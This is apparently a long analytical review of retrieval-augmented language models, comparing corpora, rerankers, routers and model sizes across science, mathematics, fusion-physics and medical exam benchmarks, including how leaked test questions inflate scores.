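The full system scores 6.1 points higher than retrieval from Wikipedia. Replacing the corpus accounts for 3.2 of those points, and the better search and extra passages account for the other 2.9. The GritLM encoder contributes 1.3 to 1.9 points and the extra passages 1.0 to 1.6, depending on which is added first. The encoder helps because it ranks passages by relevance more accurately, since rescoring the candidates with Contriever's uncompressed vectors gave 53.6, no better than skipping the second stage.

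Diversity itself added less than a point, as the combined corpus beat educational text alone by 0.9 points and mathematics alone by 0.6. Picking the better of those two sources for each exam would have given an average of about 53.0, higher than the 52.2 for everything together. That choice requires hindsight, so the comparison favours the single sources. Still, it suggests that the main advantage of a broad corpus is convenience, because it comes close to the best source for most exams without anyone having to know in advance which source that is.

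Removing one source at a time from the combined corpus gives similar results. The average fell by 1.2 points without the mathematics and by 0.7 without the educational text. Removing either copy of Wikipedia alone left it at 52.2, but the remaining copy probably contained most of the same articles, so this doesn't prove that an encyclopaedia is useless. Removing the research papers raised the average by 0.8 points, with most of the gain coming from GPQA.

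### Why a general corpus falls short

General corpora may lack the facts these exams require. This is the most obvious explanation but also the hardest to confirm, because neither team checked whether Wikipedia contains what each question needs. Shao and colleagues conjectured that MMLU needs textbooks and MedQA needs biomedical literature, and that MassiveDS had too little of either. The conjecture about MMLU has fairly good support. Educational text raised the MMLU score from 68.9% to about 72.7%, as calculated from Lyu and colleagues' scores, compared with 70.8% for Wikipedia. The conjecture about MedQA has less support, since PubMed raised the MedQA score by 1.2 points in Shao and colleagues' own tests, less than Wikipedia did.

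Llama scored 34.6% on GPQA when it read only the PDFs that Google returned and 31.9% when it read only the web pages, a difference of about 12 questions. Lyu and colleagues note that many PDFs on the web are lecture notes and solutions to problem sets, which their corpus largely lacks. The PDFs may have helped because they contain different facts from the web pages or because lecture notes explain things differently.

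A passage can also state the right fact in a form that doesn't help. An encyclopaedia article may define a formula, while an exam question requires choosing and applying it. One GPQA question asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state to those in the ground state in the atmosphere of Sirius, at 10,000 K. Compressed search returned a textbook exercise that covers the radiation of Sirius B, a companion star, but doesn't mention hydrogen. After GritLM rescored the candidates, the top passage was a forum thread in which a student works out nearly the same ratio for another star, using the rule that it equals e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the energy gap, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

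Using a worked solution can mean copying its shortcuts along with its method. The student's rule gives the listed answer, 8.11 × 10⁻⁷, but ignores that the higher level has nine times as many states as the ground level. Counting those states gives 7.26 × 10⁻⁶, which is another of the options.

The MATH scores support this explanation more broadly. Mathematical web pages and proofs helped a lot, while Wikipedia made little difference. arXiv papers, which contain far more advanced mathematics than any school competition, lowered the score by 1.2 points. The level of the text is a plausible reason, but this is conjecture. With 700 questions, the drop could be noise, or the papers' heavy notation may be hard for an encoder to match.

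Specialist vocabulary can keep a search from finding a passage that the corpus contains. The evidence for this is direct in chemistry, where one compound has many names, but on these exams it consists of a few examples. Exact word matching helped Google on a question about the commutator of two gamma matrices, which are objects in quantum field theory. Google found a page with the exact expression, while CompactDS returned related theory that was not enough to answer the question. On a question that needed Euler's formula for polyhedra, exact word matching misled Google to a page full of the volumes of other solids, while CompactDS returned the formula and an explanation.

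The evidence is best for near misses, passages on the right topic that don't help with the question. In one MMLU Pro question, the correct answer is that hash tables, which store data for fast lookup, don't make it efficient to find all records within a range. Compressed search returned a passage on how hashing works. The corpus also held a passage on why hashing is a poor choice for finding keys in a given range, but it came first only when Llama itself scored the candidates for helpfulness. For a question about Michael rolling three dice, the first result was about a different Michael and the sum of two dice. A large corpus contains many such passages for every useful one. They may be why removing the research papers raised the GPQA score, even though using those papers as the only source also raised it.

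### Passages from the wrong field

A corpus from the wrong field could do more harm than near misses. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested this with question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from Korean conference talks on medicine and finance. Six small models, with 2.4 to 9 billion parameters, answered 115 questions about the talks. On a scale from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers, they averaged 0.231 with no corpus and 0.748 with pairs from the right field. The average fell to 0.100 when medical questions came with finance pairs and vice versa.

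Most of this fall came from models not answering. Four of the six mostly stopped answering and scored between 0 and 0.068. The other two kept answering and scored 0.225 and 0.218, close to or somewhat below their scores without passages. The irrelevant text seems to have led the four models to treat questions as unanswerable, including ones they had previously got right.

This probably explains why unsuitable corpora lowered scores so little in Lyu and colleagues' table, where even the worst, arXiv, lowered them by only 0.3 points on average. Most of those exams are multiple choice, so a model can fall back on its memory to pick an option. When a small model answers open questions with the wrong corpus, the results are likely to be more like Shin and Kim's. A mixed corpus reduces the risk if it includes the right field. Shao and colleagues found that their retriever drew more often on scientific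 papers for medical questions and on Wikipedia and web pages for Google queries, without being told each question's field.

### Better ranking and a larger model

Lyu and colleagues estimated how much choosing better passages could raise scores. For each question, they took 100 passages found by the compressed search, measured how much each one raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and put the best three in the prompt. This oracle reranking raised the average over MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval from 63.0% to 71.2%. Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, scored 70.1% on the same exams without retrieval.

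The first 100 results therefore often included useful passages that the system did not select. But 71.2% is a generous estimate of what better ranking could achieve, because the method uses the correct answer to choose passages, and a few of any 100 will steer a model towards the right option by chance. When Llama scored the candidates for helpfulness instead, which requires no answer key, the average over all five exams rose by only 0.9 points, to 56.0.

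Retrieval still helped the 70B model on most exams, though by less. Its average rose from 68.8% to 71.2%, with gains of 7.6 points on MMLU Pro and 4.7 on MATH. The exception was GPQA, where the model's score fell in all three subjects.

| GPQA subject | Questions | 8B, closed-book | 8B, CompactDS | 70B, closed-book | 70B, CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 187 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
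| Biology | 78 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| Chemistry | 183 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The case for CompactDS is thus weakest on GPQA, the most specialised of the five exams. Its questions have four options, and in physics and chemistry the 8B model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. With CompactDS it got 11 more of the 448 questions right, a relative gain of 8%, though the paper's abstract reports 14%. The 70B model, which had far more knowledge to begin with, got 18 fewer right with CompactDS.

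The biology scores are especially uncertain because each question is worth 1.3 points. The standard Wikipedia set had the best biology score of any single source, 53.8%, but that is only five questions above the closed-book score. The 70B model's biology score dropped by four questions.

### Test questions in the corpus

Exam questions circulate on the web with their answers, so a retriever can find the answer to the exact question being tested. A gain from such a passage doesn't show whether the corpus would help with a new question. Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent this by comparing every paragraph in their corpus with every test question. They divided the number of 13-word sequences the two shared by the number that occurred in either, and removed the paragraph if the result was above 70%.

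This rule catches bare copies of a question but can miss copies that include the solution, which are more damaging. If a paragraph gives the full question and then a solution of equal length, the paragraph and the question share only about half of their sequences, so the paragraph stays in the corpus. For Google results, the team used a much stricter rule and removed any paragraph that shared even one 13-word sequence with the question. They also blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish test sets. Filtering lowered the scores with Google from 73.1% to 70.5% on MMLU, from 46.4% to 42.8% on MMLU Pro and from 33.3% to 31.9% on GPQA. Some of that loss may come from removing legitimate passages that happened to share a phrase with the question.

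They don't report how CompactDS would score under the stricter rule. In tests on eight of its sources, the looser rule slightly lowered the scores on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval and raised them on GPQA and MATH. So obvious copies did not produce the gain on MATH. But problems very similar to the test questions may have contributed. For the question about Michael's three dice, GritLM's top passage was a solved problem about Nathan's two dice, which ends with the same request to "Express your answer as a common fraction". The two problems may well come from the same collection.

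Other researchers have measured how often web searches turn up test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ran web searches for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained both a large part of the question's wording and the correct answer. The rate was 18.1% in science and technical subjects. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked only for copies on Hugging Face. Perplexity's search agents found copies there of 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions and about 3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder test. Blocking the site lowered accuracy by about 15 points on the affected questions, or roughly half a point on a whole exam.

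Searches are far more likely to turn up exam questions with their answers when the exams are older. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions from 2022, the agent found the question together with its answer in nearly a quarter of cases. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before such a find and 79% of the time one step later. On the newer MedXpertQA, the agent made such finds in about 1% of cases.

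Finding leaked answers doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. A restricted corpus can also leak answers. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but found them for 78% of PubMedQA questions, which come from PubMed abstracts.

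### Google Search and Search-o1

Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google. They took the first ten results for each question, extracted the text, cut it into chunks of up to 512 words, and used Contriever to select the best three. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.3% with the Google results and 55.1% with CompactDS.

The stricter filter on Google's results accounts for part of this difference. Without it, Google trails CompactDS by 2.2 points instead of 4.8 on MMLU and by 6.7 instead of 10.3 on MMLU Pro, and it leads by 0.9 points on GPQA. The remaining gap on MMLU Pro is large enough to suggest that CompactDS has a real advantage on that exam.

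One reason is that ten web documents offer little to choose from, and some sites blocked the program that tried to read them. With oracle reranking, Llama scored 48.2% on MMLU Pro with Google's results and 63.1% with those from CompactDS. Giving the model ten chunks instead of three didn't change its average score with Google's results. Splitting each question into up to three searches, which should help when a question needs several facts, raised that average by only 0.3 points. But the system wrote all the searches in advance, so later ones couldn't use what earlier ones had found.

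Search-o1, a 2025 system, removes that restriction by letting QwQ 32B search the web while it works through a problem and read the results before continuing. Lyu and colleagues gave the same model passages from a single search of CompactDS and compared its scores with those that Search-o1's developers had reported. They used GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

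| Setup with QwQ 32B | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-o1's developers: no retrieval | 58.1 | 83.2 |
| Search-o1's developers: single web search | 61.6 | 85.0 |
| Search-o1 | 63.6 | 86.4 |
| Lyu and colleagues: no retrieval | 58.1 | 91.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues: single Google search | 63.1 | 94.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues: CompactDS | 63.1 | 93.2 |

Lyu and colleagues write that their simple system matches or exceeds Search-o1. The two do match on GPQA Diamond, where they are one question apart. On MATH-500, their model scored higher than Search-o1 before it retrieved anything, probably because of different prompts or settings, so the gains from retrieval are a fairer comparison. Search-o1 gained 5.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.2 on MATH-500, while CompactDS gained 5.0 and 2.2.

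Repeated search therefore had at most a small advantage over one good search on these exams. This may be due more to the exams than to repeated search itself, because an exam question usually states everything needed to look up the relevant theory. The K-17 question, in contrast, requires the name of a solvent that only the first search can reveal.

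## Why stronger models gain less from the same corpora

With CompactDS, Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.8 points on average across five exams, while Llama 3.3 70B gained only 2.4. Xu and colleagues used a different corpus and found that gains fell more steeply. On MMLU's science and engineering subjects, retrieval raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 38.8% to 47.7%, but GPT-4o's only from 77.3% to 77.5%.

Stronger models may gain less from retrieval because they already know the facts in the corpus, or because their remaining errors do not come from missing facts. A corpus of more obscure facts could help in the first case but not in the second. There is evidence for both explanations. There is also evidence that a poorly matched corpus exaggerates the decline in gains.

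### The same passages for seven models

Xu and colleagues searched MassiveDS, a 1.4-trillion-token corpus built by Shao and colleagues. They divided it into ten sources: Wikipedia, PubMed, two sets of research papers (peS2o and arXiv), books, mathematics, GitHub code, Stack Exchange and two collections of web pages (C4 and Common Crawl). A dense retriever picked five passages per question, either from one source or from all ten. The search depended only on the question, so the models should all have received the same passages, and differences in their gains come from the models themselves.

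Besides MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the question sets were ARC Challenge (school science), CSBench (computer science), SciQ (science questions, asked here without answer options) and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts). None of them includes hop labels. The table gives percentage scores without retrieval and with retrieval from all ten sources.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
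| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.1 → 55.2 | 26.1 → 29.3 | 46.5 → 59.8 | 3.4 → 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 → 60.6 | 30.1 → 38.9 | 42.3 → 64.5 | 0.9 → 29.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 → 68.9 | 41.1 → 45.2 | 53.0 → 64.1 | 6.8 → 33.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.9 → 71.3 | 44.6 → 48.2 | 63.1 → 65.2 | 7.9 → 34.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.8 → 78.3 | 54.0 → 55.2 | 70.5 → 66.0 | 10.5 → 34.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.6 → 74.1 | 43.8 → 44.8 | 69.0 → 63.4 | 14.4 → 40.4 |
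| GPT-4o | 83.3 → 82.8 | 55.4 → 55.6 | 72.0 → 69.0 | 34.3 → 46.3 |

On MMLU, retrieval added over seven points for the two Llama models but half a point for Qwen3 32B, and both GPT models did slightly worse with it. GPT-4o lost about a point in both the social sciences and the humanities. A model's closed-book score predicts its gain better than its parameter count does. Qwen3 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 13 points higher closed-book and gained 2.9 points from retrieval, compared with Llama's 7.6.

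The SciQ losses may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Xu and colleagues counted a SciQ answer as correct only if it matched the reference wording exactly, so GPT-4o would score lower if a passage led it to use a different term for the correct answer.

The pattern has other exceptions. On MMLU-Pro, the weakest model gained less than Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because it was too small to use the passages well. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) found that models below 7 billion parameters have trouble using passages even when they contain the answer. Distractors also hurt some strong models more than others. Qwen3 32B lost 2.5 points on ARC Challenge and 3.8 on CSBench, while GPT-4o changed by less than a point on each.

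Studies in different fields have found similar declines. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026), retrieval greatly improved GPT-4.1 nano's classification of risks in messages, while larger models gained little and sometimes changed correct classifications to incorrect ones. *M4-RAG* (2025), which tested models on questions about images from many cultures, found that the gain shrank as models got larger, though reasoning models kept it up to larger sizes.

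### Obscure facts and lost answers

On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B gained 29 points, and even GPT-4o gained 12. Xu and colleagues mostly report relative gains, which exaggerate the contrast between models here. Llama's score rose more than thirtyfold, but only because it started at 0.9%.

Wikipedia alone raised GPT-4o's score to 42.5%, which was most of the model's improvement, even though the team had removed the questions written from Wikipedia pages. A general corpus can therefore help a strong model a lot when the questions ask for single facts of the kind found in an encyclopaedia. The K-17 question is harder to answer from Wikipedia because its first fact appears only in a research paper.

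Each of the other nine sources lowered GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA, to between 24.8% and 28.8%. PubMed held almost none of the answers, and GPT-4o gave a net quarter fewer correct answers with its passages than from memory. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 10.5% to 1.5%, a loss of 86% of its correct answers. Llama 3.2 3B fell by only two points because it had few correct answers to begin with.

A small formula shows why the gain shrinks as a model's knowledge grows. Let m be the closed-book score, s the share of questions for which the passages supply the needed facts, u the model's score on those questions, and b the share of its correct answers that it drops when the passages don't help. Then

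gain = s(u − m) − (1 − s) · m · b

With s = 0.35, u = 0.9 and b = 0.05, a model that starts at 40% gains 16 points and one that starts at 80% gains 1, even though both read the same passages equally well. The formula assumes that the model's knowledge is independent of the corpus, and any overlap reduces the gain further.

The first explanation for the decline corresponds to a high m in this formula. The second corresponds to a u barely higher than m, because the passages don't address the model's errors.

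### Errors that more facts would not fix

MMLU offers limited evidence on the second explanation because GPT-4o started at 83%. MMLU-Pro is more informative because GPT-4o got 45% of the questions wrong, which left plenty of room to improve. The same passages that raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.8 points raised GPT-4o's by only 0.2.

Many of those errors came from the prompt, which told models to reply with a single letter. In *MMLU-Pro*, the paper that introduced the exam, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o five worked examples and let it write out its reasoning. It scored 72.6% without any retrieved facts, 17 points more than in Xu and colleagues' closed-book test. Wang, Ma and colleagues examined 120 of the remaining errors and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation.

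Together, these figures suggest that missing knowledge accounts for only about 10 of the 45 points GPT-4o lost in Xu and colleagues' test (35% of the 27 points it still lost after reasoning step by step). The estimate is rough because the two tests used different prompts and a single error can involve both a missing fact and bad reasoning. But it supports the second explanation for most of GPT-4o's errors on this exam.

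With the right facts, GPT-4o might have recovered ten more points, but retrieval from MassiveDS recovered almost none of them. Either the corpus lacked those facts, the search missed them, or distracting passages made GPT-4o lose about as many correct answers as it gained from retrieval.

### Reranking and choosing a source

To test whether better ranking would help, Xu and colleagues reranked the first 30 results and kept the best five. With all ten sources, this changed each model's scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro by at most 1.1 points. The effect was larger on SciQ, where Llama 3.2 3B gained another 5.6 points, and on SimpleQA, where Qwen3 8B gained 3.7.

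They conclude that improving retrieval through reranking is not enough. This is true of the reranker they used, but it doesn't show that the first search worked well, because a reranker can't recover a passage that the search left out of its top 30 from a corpus of over a trillion tokens. Lyu and colleagues' oracle reranking, which picked from 100 candidates, substantially raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but nobody has reported the same test for GPT-4o.

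Another possibility is that the right source exists for each question, but passages from other sources displace its passages in the retrieved results. Xu and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly only when it used one particular source. For Llama 3.1 8B, these ranged from 8% of questions on ARC Challenge to nearly 40% on SimpleQA. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that systems need to choose a source for each question.

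On multiple-choice exams, guessing produces many such cases. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a question and guesses afresh in every run. The chance that it is wrong without retrieval and right with exactly one of the ten sources is

10 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 14%

with four options, and 10 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% with ten. Llama 3.1 8B's closed-book scores imply that it was guessing on about 63% of MMLU questions and 78% of MMLU-Pro questions. Chance alone would then produce single-source successes on about 9% of MMLU questions and 27% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 16% and 22% in the experiment. In reality the guesses aren't independent, because a model often favours the same option whatever it reads, and this could push the expected figures up or down.

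The distribution of successes among the sources also points to chance. On MMLU, each source was the only one to produce a correct answer on between 1.0% and 2.2% of questions, and this share was higher for GitHub code than for Wikipedia. It is hard to see why code would be uniquely helpful on more questions about history, law and medicine than an encyclopaedia. On SimpleQA, which has no options to guess from, Wikipedia accounted for 23.8 of the 39.7 points and PubMed for less than 0.1, a difference that reflects what the sources contain. Running the model ten times with different passages from a single source would have shown how many successes to expect from chance, but the paper reports no such control.

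The SimpleQA count doesn't show that searching everything fails, either, because it almost certainly includes many questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with both searches. The model answered 28.6% of the questions correctly with Wikipedia alone and 29.9% with the combined search. If the combined search had failed on every question credited to Wikipedia alone, it would have lost five-sixths of Wikipedia's successes, even though it also searched Wikipedia's articles.

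### Asking a model to pick the source

Routing means choosing a source for each question. Xu and colleagues used three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, as routers. Each router read the question and a one-sentence description of every source, then chose one source or no retrieval. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o answered MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions using passages from the chosen source.

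Routing queries to selected sources did not consistently beat searching all ten, whether the model chose directly or after written reasoning. It often did worse, and sometimes did worse than no retrieval. Larger routers were no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to tell which source holds the needed information when sources overlap, and that their training rarely includes such comparisons.

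The router also had less information than a search of the whole corpus, because it used only the descriptions, whereas the search compares the question with the passages themselves. When the router chose wrongly, the system could not retrieve the passages from the other sources.

The results fell well short of a perfect router, which always picks a source that leads to the right answer. But guessing inflates the perfect router's score even more than it inflates the single-source counts. With ten sources and the option of no retrieval, the perfect router has eleven chances to find a correct answer. With such a router, a model that guessed independently each time would score 96% on four-option questions and 69% on ten-option ones. Much of the gap is therefore impossible for a real router to close.

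Later work suggests that the choice of retriever often makes little difference. *RAGCompass* (2026) found that the two best retrievers were nearly tied on 66.7% of queries, while none answered another 14.7%. On the remaining queries, about a fifth of the total, its trained router scored 0.355, compared with 0.751 for a perfect router. It still beat the best single retriever on all four datasets not used in its training, which three routers that used only the query never did.

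*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found a similar limit in choosing which language model should answer a question. The 21 methods it tested reached about the same accuracy, far below that of a perfect router, and more training data or larger encoders helped only modestly. The paper attributes this to routers having to predict success before seeing any attempt at an answer. A router that chooses a corpus before seeing any passages has the same problem.

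Routing may work better when the sources are clearly different, because deciding whether a question needs a database or a document is probably easier than choosing between two collections of web pages. On two sets of financial questions, the rule-based system in *Learning to Route* (2025) chose a database, documents, both or neither in proportions close to those of a perfect router, though this doesn't prove that it chose correctly for each question.

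### A larger gain from a different corpus

Lyu and colleagues' results show that a small gain from one corpus doesn't rule out a larger gain from another, even for a strong model. Their 70B model improved by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro with CompactDS, although its closed-book score was already slightly higher than GPT-4o's in Xu and colleagues' test. Both studies also tested two of the same smaller models.

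| Model, MMLU-Pro | Xu and colleagues | Gain | Lyu and colleagues | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1 → 38.9 | 8.8 | 39.8 → 53.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.6 → 48.2 | 3.6 | 49.4 → 60.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.0 → 55.2 | 1.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 → 55.6 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 57.8 → 65.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen3 8B gained three times as much in Lyu and colleagues' tests as in Xu and colleagues'. Stronger models gained less in both studies, but the gains shrank far more slowly with CompactDS.

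Several differences could explain this. CompactDS includes educational text from PDFs, which helped more on MMLU-Pro than any other single source. The second stage of its search uses a much larger encoder, and the model received ten passages instead of five. Lyu and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, while Xu and colleagues used none. These examples probably explain much of the higher closed-book scores and may also help a model use passages.

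Leaked questions could be another reason. MMLU-Pro took some of its questions from a website that publishes problems with full solutions, so a corpus rich in educational text may contain solutions to those questions. Lyu and colleagues' filter could have missed the longer ones.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time for a strong model. The corpus and the search are the most likely causes, because Lyu and colleagues found that both mattered for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o might therefore have gained from CompactDS too, but no one has tested this.

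### Fusion physics in 2026

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and in a narrower field, inertial confinement fusion. In this kind of fusion, lasers or other drivers compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its nuclei fuse. Physicists, mostly at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote 250 questions, and two specialists checked each one. All but one require the model to write its own answer. About a quarter ask for a numerical calculation, another quarter for a derivation, and most of the rest for an explanation or the relevant equation.

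Three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had written them. An answer with a serious physics error could score at most 40, even if its final number was right. Two research agents, URSA and Open Deep Research, supplied evidence from the literature.

| Model | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
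| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

With evidence from the literature, Gemma 4, a smaller open model, gained about 14 points because it made fewer serious errors, while GPT-5.4's gains were not statistically significant. With only 250 questions, the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points for GPT-5.4, but a gain as large as Gemma's is very unlikely. Even with the evidence, Gemma scored well below closed-book GPT-5.4.

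Radha and colleagues suggest that retrieval matters less when a strong model already contains the relevant information, but their results indicate that this is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.4 was still missing almost 37 points. Of the four main question types, it did worst on numerical calculations, scoring 55.3. The graders found serious errors in 58% to 71% of the numerical answers, depending on the model. These errors included wrong units and inconsistent dimensions, which retrieving more text is unlikely to fix.

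In a separate experiment that supports this, the team trained a 49-billion-parameter model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on question-and-answer pairs, most of them on general mathematics and science. Its score rose by 18.4 points on qualitative questions but only 4.4 on numerical ones. Learning more about the field seems to have helped least with calculation, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the question-and-answer pairs.

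Some of GPT-5.4's errors look like missing knowledge. It scored only 67.8 on questions that mostly ask for the relevant equation, which a good reference work should supply. The paper doesn't break down the retrieval results by question type, so retrieval may have helped on these questions and hurt on others. It also doesn't report whether the agents found the equations GPT-5.4 had missed.

One problem shows how hard it can be to separate a missing fact from a failure of judgement. A light fluid supports a heavy one under strong acceleration, and a ripple 1 micrometre high and 100 micrometres long grows at the boundary between them. The question asks for its height after 1 and 3.3 nanoseconds. At first the height follows

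η(t) = η₀ cosh(γt), with γ = √(Agk)

where η₀ is the starting height, A measures the difference in density, g is the acceleration and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. This gives about 2.6 micrometres at 1 nanosecond. At 3.3 nanoseconds it gives about 100 micrometres, as much as the wavelength itself, but the formula holds only while the ripple is small. After about 1.9 nanoseconds, the ripple grows at a roughly constant speed, and one of the study's two methods puts the later height at about 33 micrometres.

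None of the four top-scoring models calculated the later height correctly from memory. Two warned that the first formula no longer applied, while GPT-5.4 ignored the change and used an exponential formula for both times. The team also tried five setups with retrieved evidence and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Retrieval improved the discussion of when the first formula stops applying but didn't lead to the right answer.

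GPT-5.6 Sol did solve the problem when the team rewrote the prompt to state that growth changes from the first form to a constant speed, and asked for a simple model of the transition. The new prompt contained neither the formula for the later speed nor the papers behind it, so the model could supply the mathematics once it knew which physical picture to use. A retrieved passage could in principle have provided that picture, so the original failure was not purely an error of reasoning. But the system would have had to recognise that the ripple had grown too large for the first formula, search for what happens next and apply the result.

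## Medical exam questions: large early gains, small later ones

Retrieval helped much more in early medical tests than it helped GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on science questions. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% over step-by-step reasoning alone. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly found changes of a few percentage points, often for the worse.

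Stronger models account for only part of this difference. Most of the early gain came from questions based on research abstracts that were also in the corpus. Retrieval helped little on medical exams even in 2024.

Many exam questions require several linked facts, though none of these exams has labelled hops. For example, a licensing question may include a patient's symptoms but not the name of the disease, and the answer is the drug to give. To choose the drug, the test-taker must first work out the diagnosis, which is the bridge entity.

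### Where the 18% came from

Xiong and colleagues tested six models on MIRAGE, a benchmark they built from 7,663 existing questions. Most come from three exam sets: MedQA (US licensing exams), MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) and the medical subjects of MMLU. The rest come from PubMedQA and BioASQ, which ask yes-or-no questions about research findings. Both normally supply the relevant text, but the team removed it so that their system, MedRAG, had to find it.

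MedRAG searched a combined corpus of PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. It merged the rankings of four retrievers and gave the models the top 32 passages. The models reasoned step by step both with and without passages. The table shows their average percentage scores on the three exam sets and on the two research sets.

| Model | Exams, closed-book | Exams, MedRAG | Research, closed-book | Research, MedRAG |
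|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 55.1 | 78.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.8 | 64.1 | 56.4 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 | 62.2 |
| Meditron 70B | 54.5 | 55.9 | 60.9 | 66.6 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 47.7 | 47.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

The 18% is a relative gain, and only GPT-3.5 achieved it. Its average over all five sets rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, or 10.9 points, but its average over the three exam sets rose by only 2.3 points. GPT-4 did worse with retrieval on all three.

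The overall average also gives the 500 PubMedQA questions as much weight as the 4,183 from MedMCQA. If every question counts equally, GPT-3.5's gain falls from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 to 0.4.

PubMedQA was close to a test in which the model is given the right document, since the abstract each question was based on was the first search result 79.6% of the time. GPT-4 scored 39.6% without retrieval, not much better than guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe", and 70.6% with it. Retrieval clearly works when one document in the corpus answers the question and resembles it closely, but neither condition holds for an exam question about an unnamed disease.

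Xiong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 passages from each corpus separately.

| Corpus | Exams | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 55.1 |
| Wikipedia | 64.2 | 51.5 |
| PubMed | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| StatPearls | 64.3 | 45.2 |
| Textbooks | 65.8 | 45.5 |
| All four | 66.7 | 78.8 |

Retrieving from Wikipedia, PubMed and StatPearls barely changed exam scores. Even textbooks that students use to prepare for the US licensing exam added only 1.4 points. The exam sets don't mark which passages each question needs, so we can't tell from these scores whether the corpora lacked the facts or the search missed them. On the research questions, textbooks and StatPearls lowered the score by about ten points, probably because passages on the wrong subject led GPT-3.5 to miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

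GPT-3.5 also needed many passages to benefit from retrieval on exams. Retrieving eight or fewer could lower its scores, but they improved as more were added, up to about 32. On PubMedQA, one passage was enough for high accuracy, and adding more reduced accuracy.

### Five open models on ten question sets

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) present their results in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* as a challenge to the 18% figure. They tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of medical questions. Their four corpora were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, the 18 textbooks, Yahoo Answers (a general question-and-answer site) and HealthCareMagic (doctors' replies to patients). Each run used one of four retrievers and five passages per question.

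The table gives average accuracy on the three multiple-choice sets.

| Model | None | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

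Retrieval lowered 18 of the 20 averages, and the two gains were half a point or less. Even so, the table probably overstates how well retrieval works. Its scores are higher than those the paper reports for any single retriever, so they seem to combine the best retriever for each exam.

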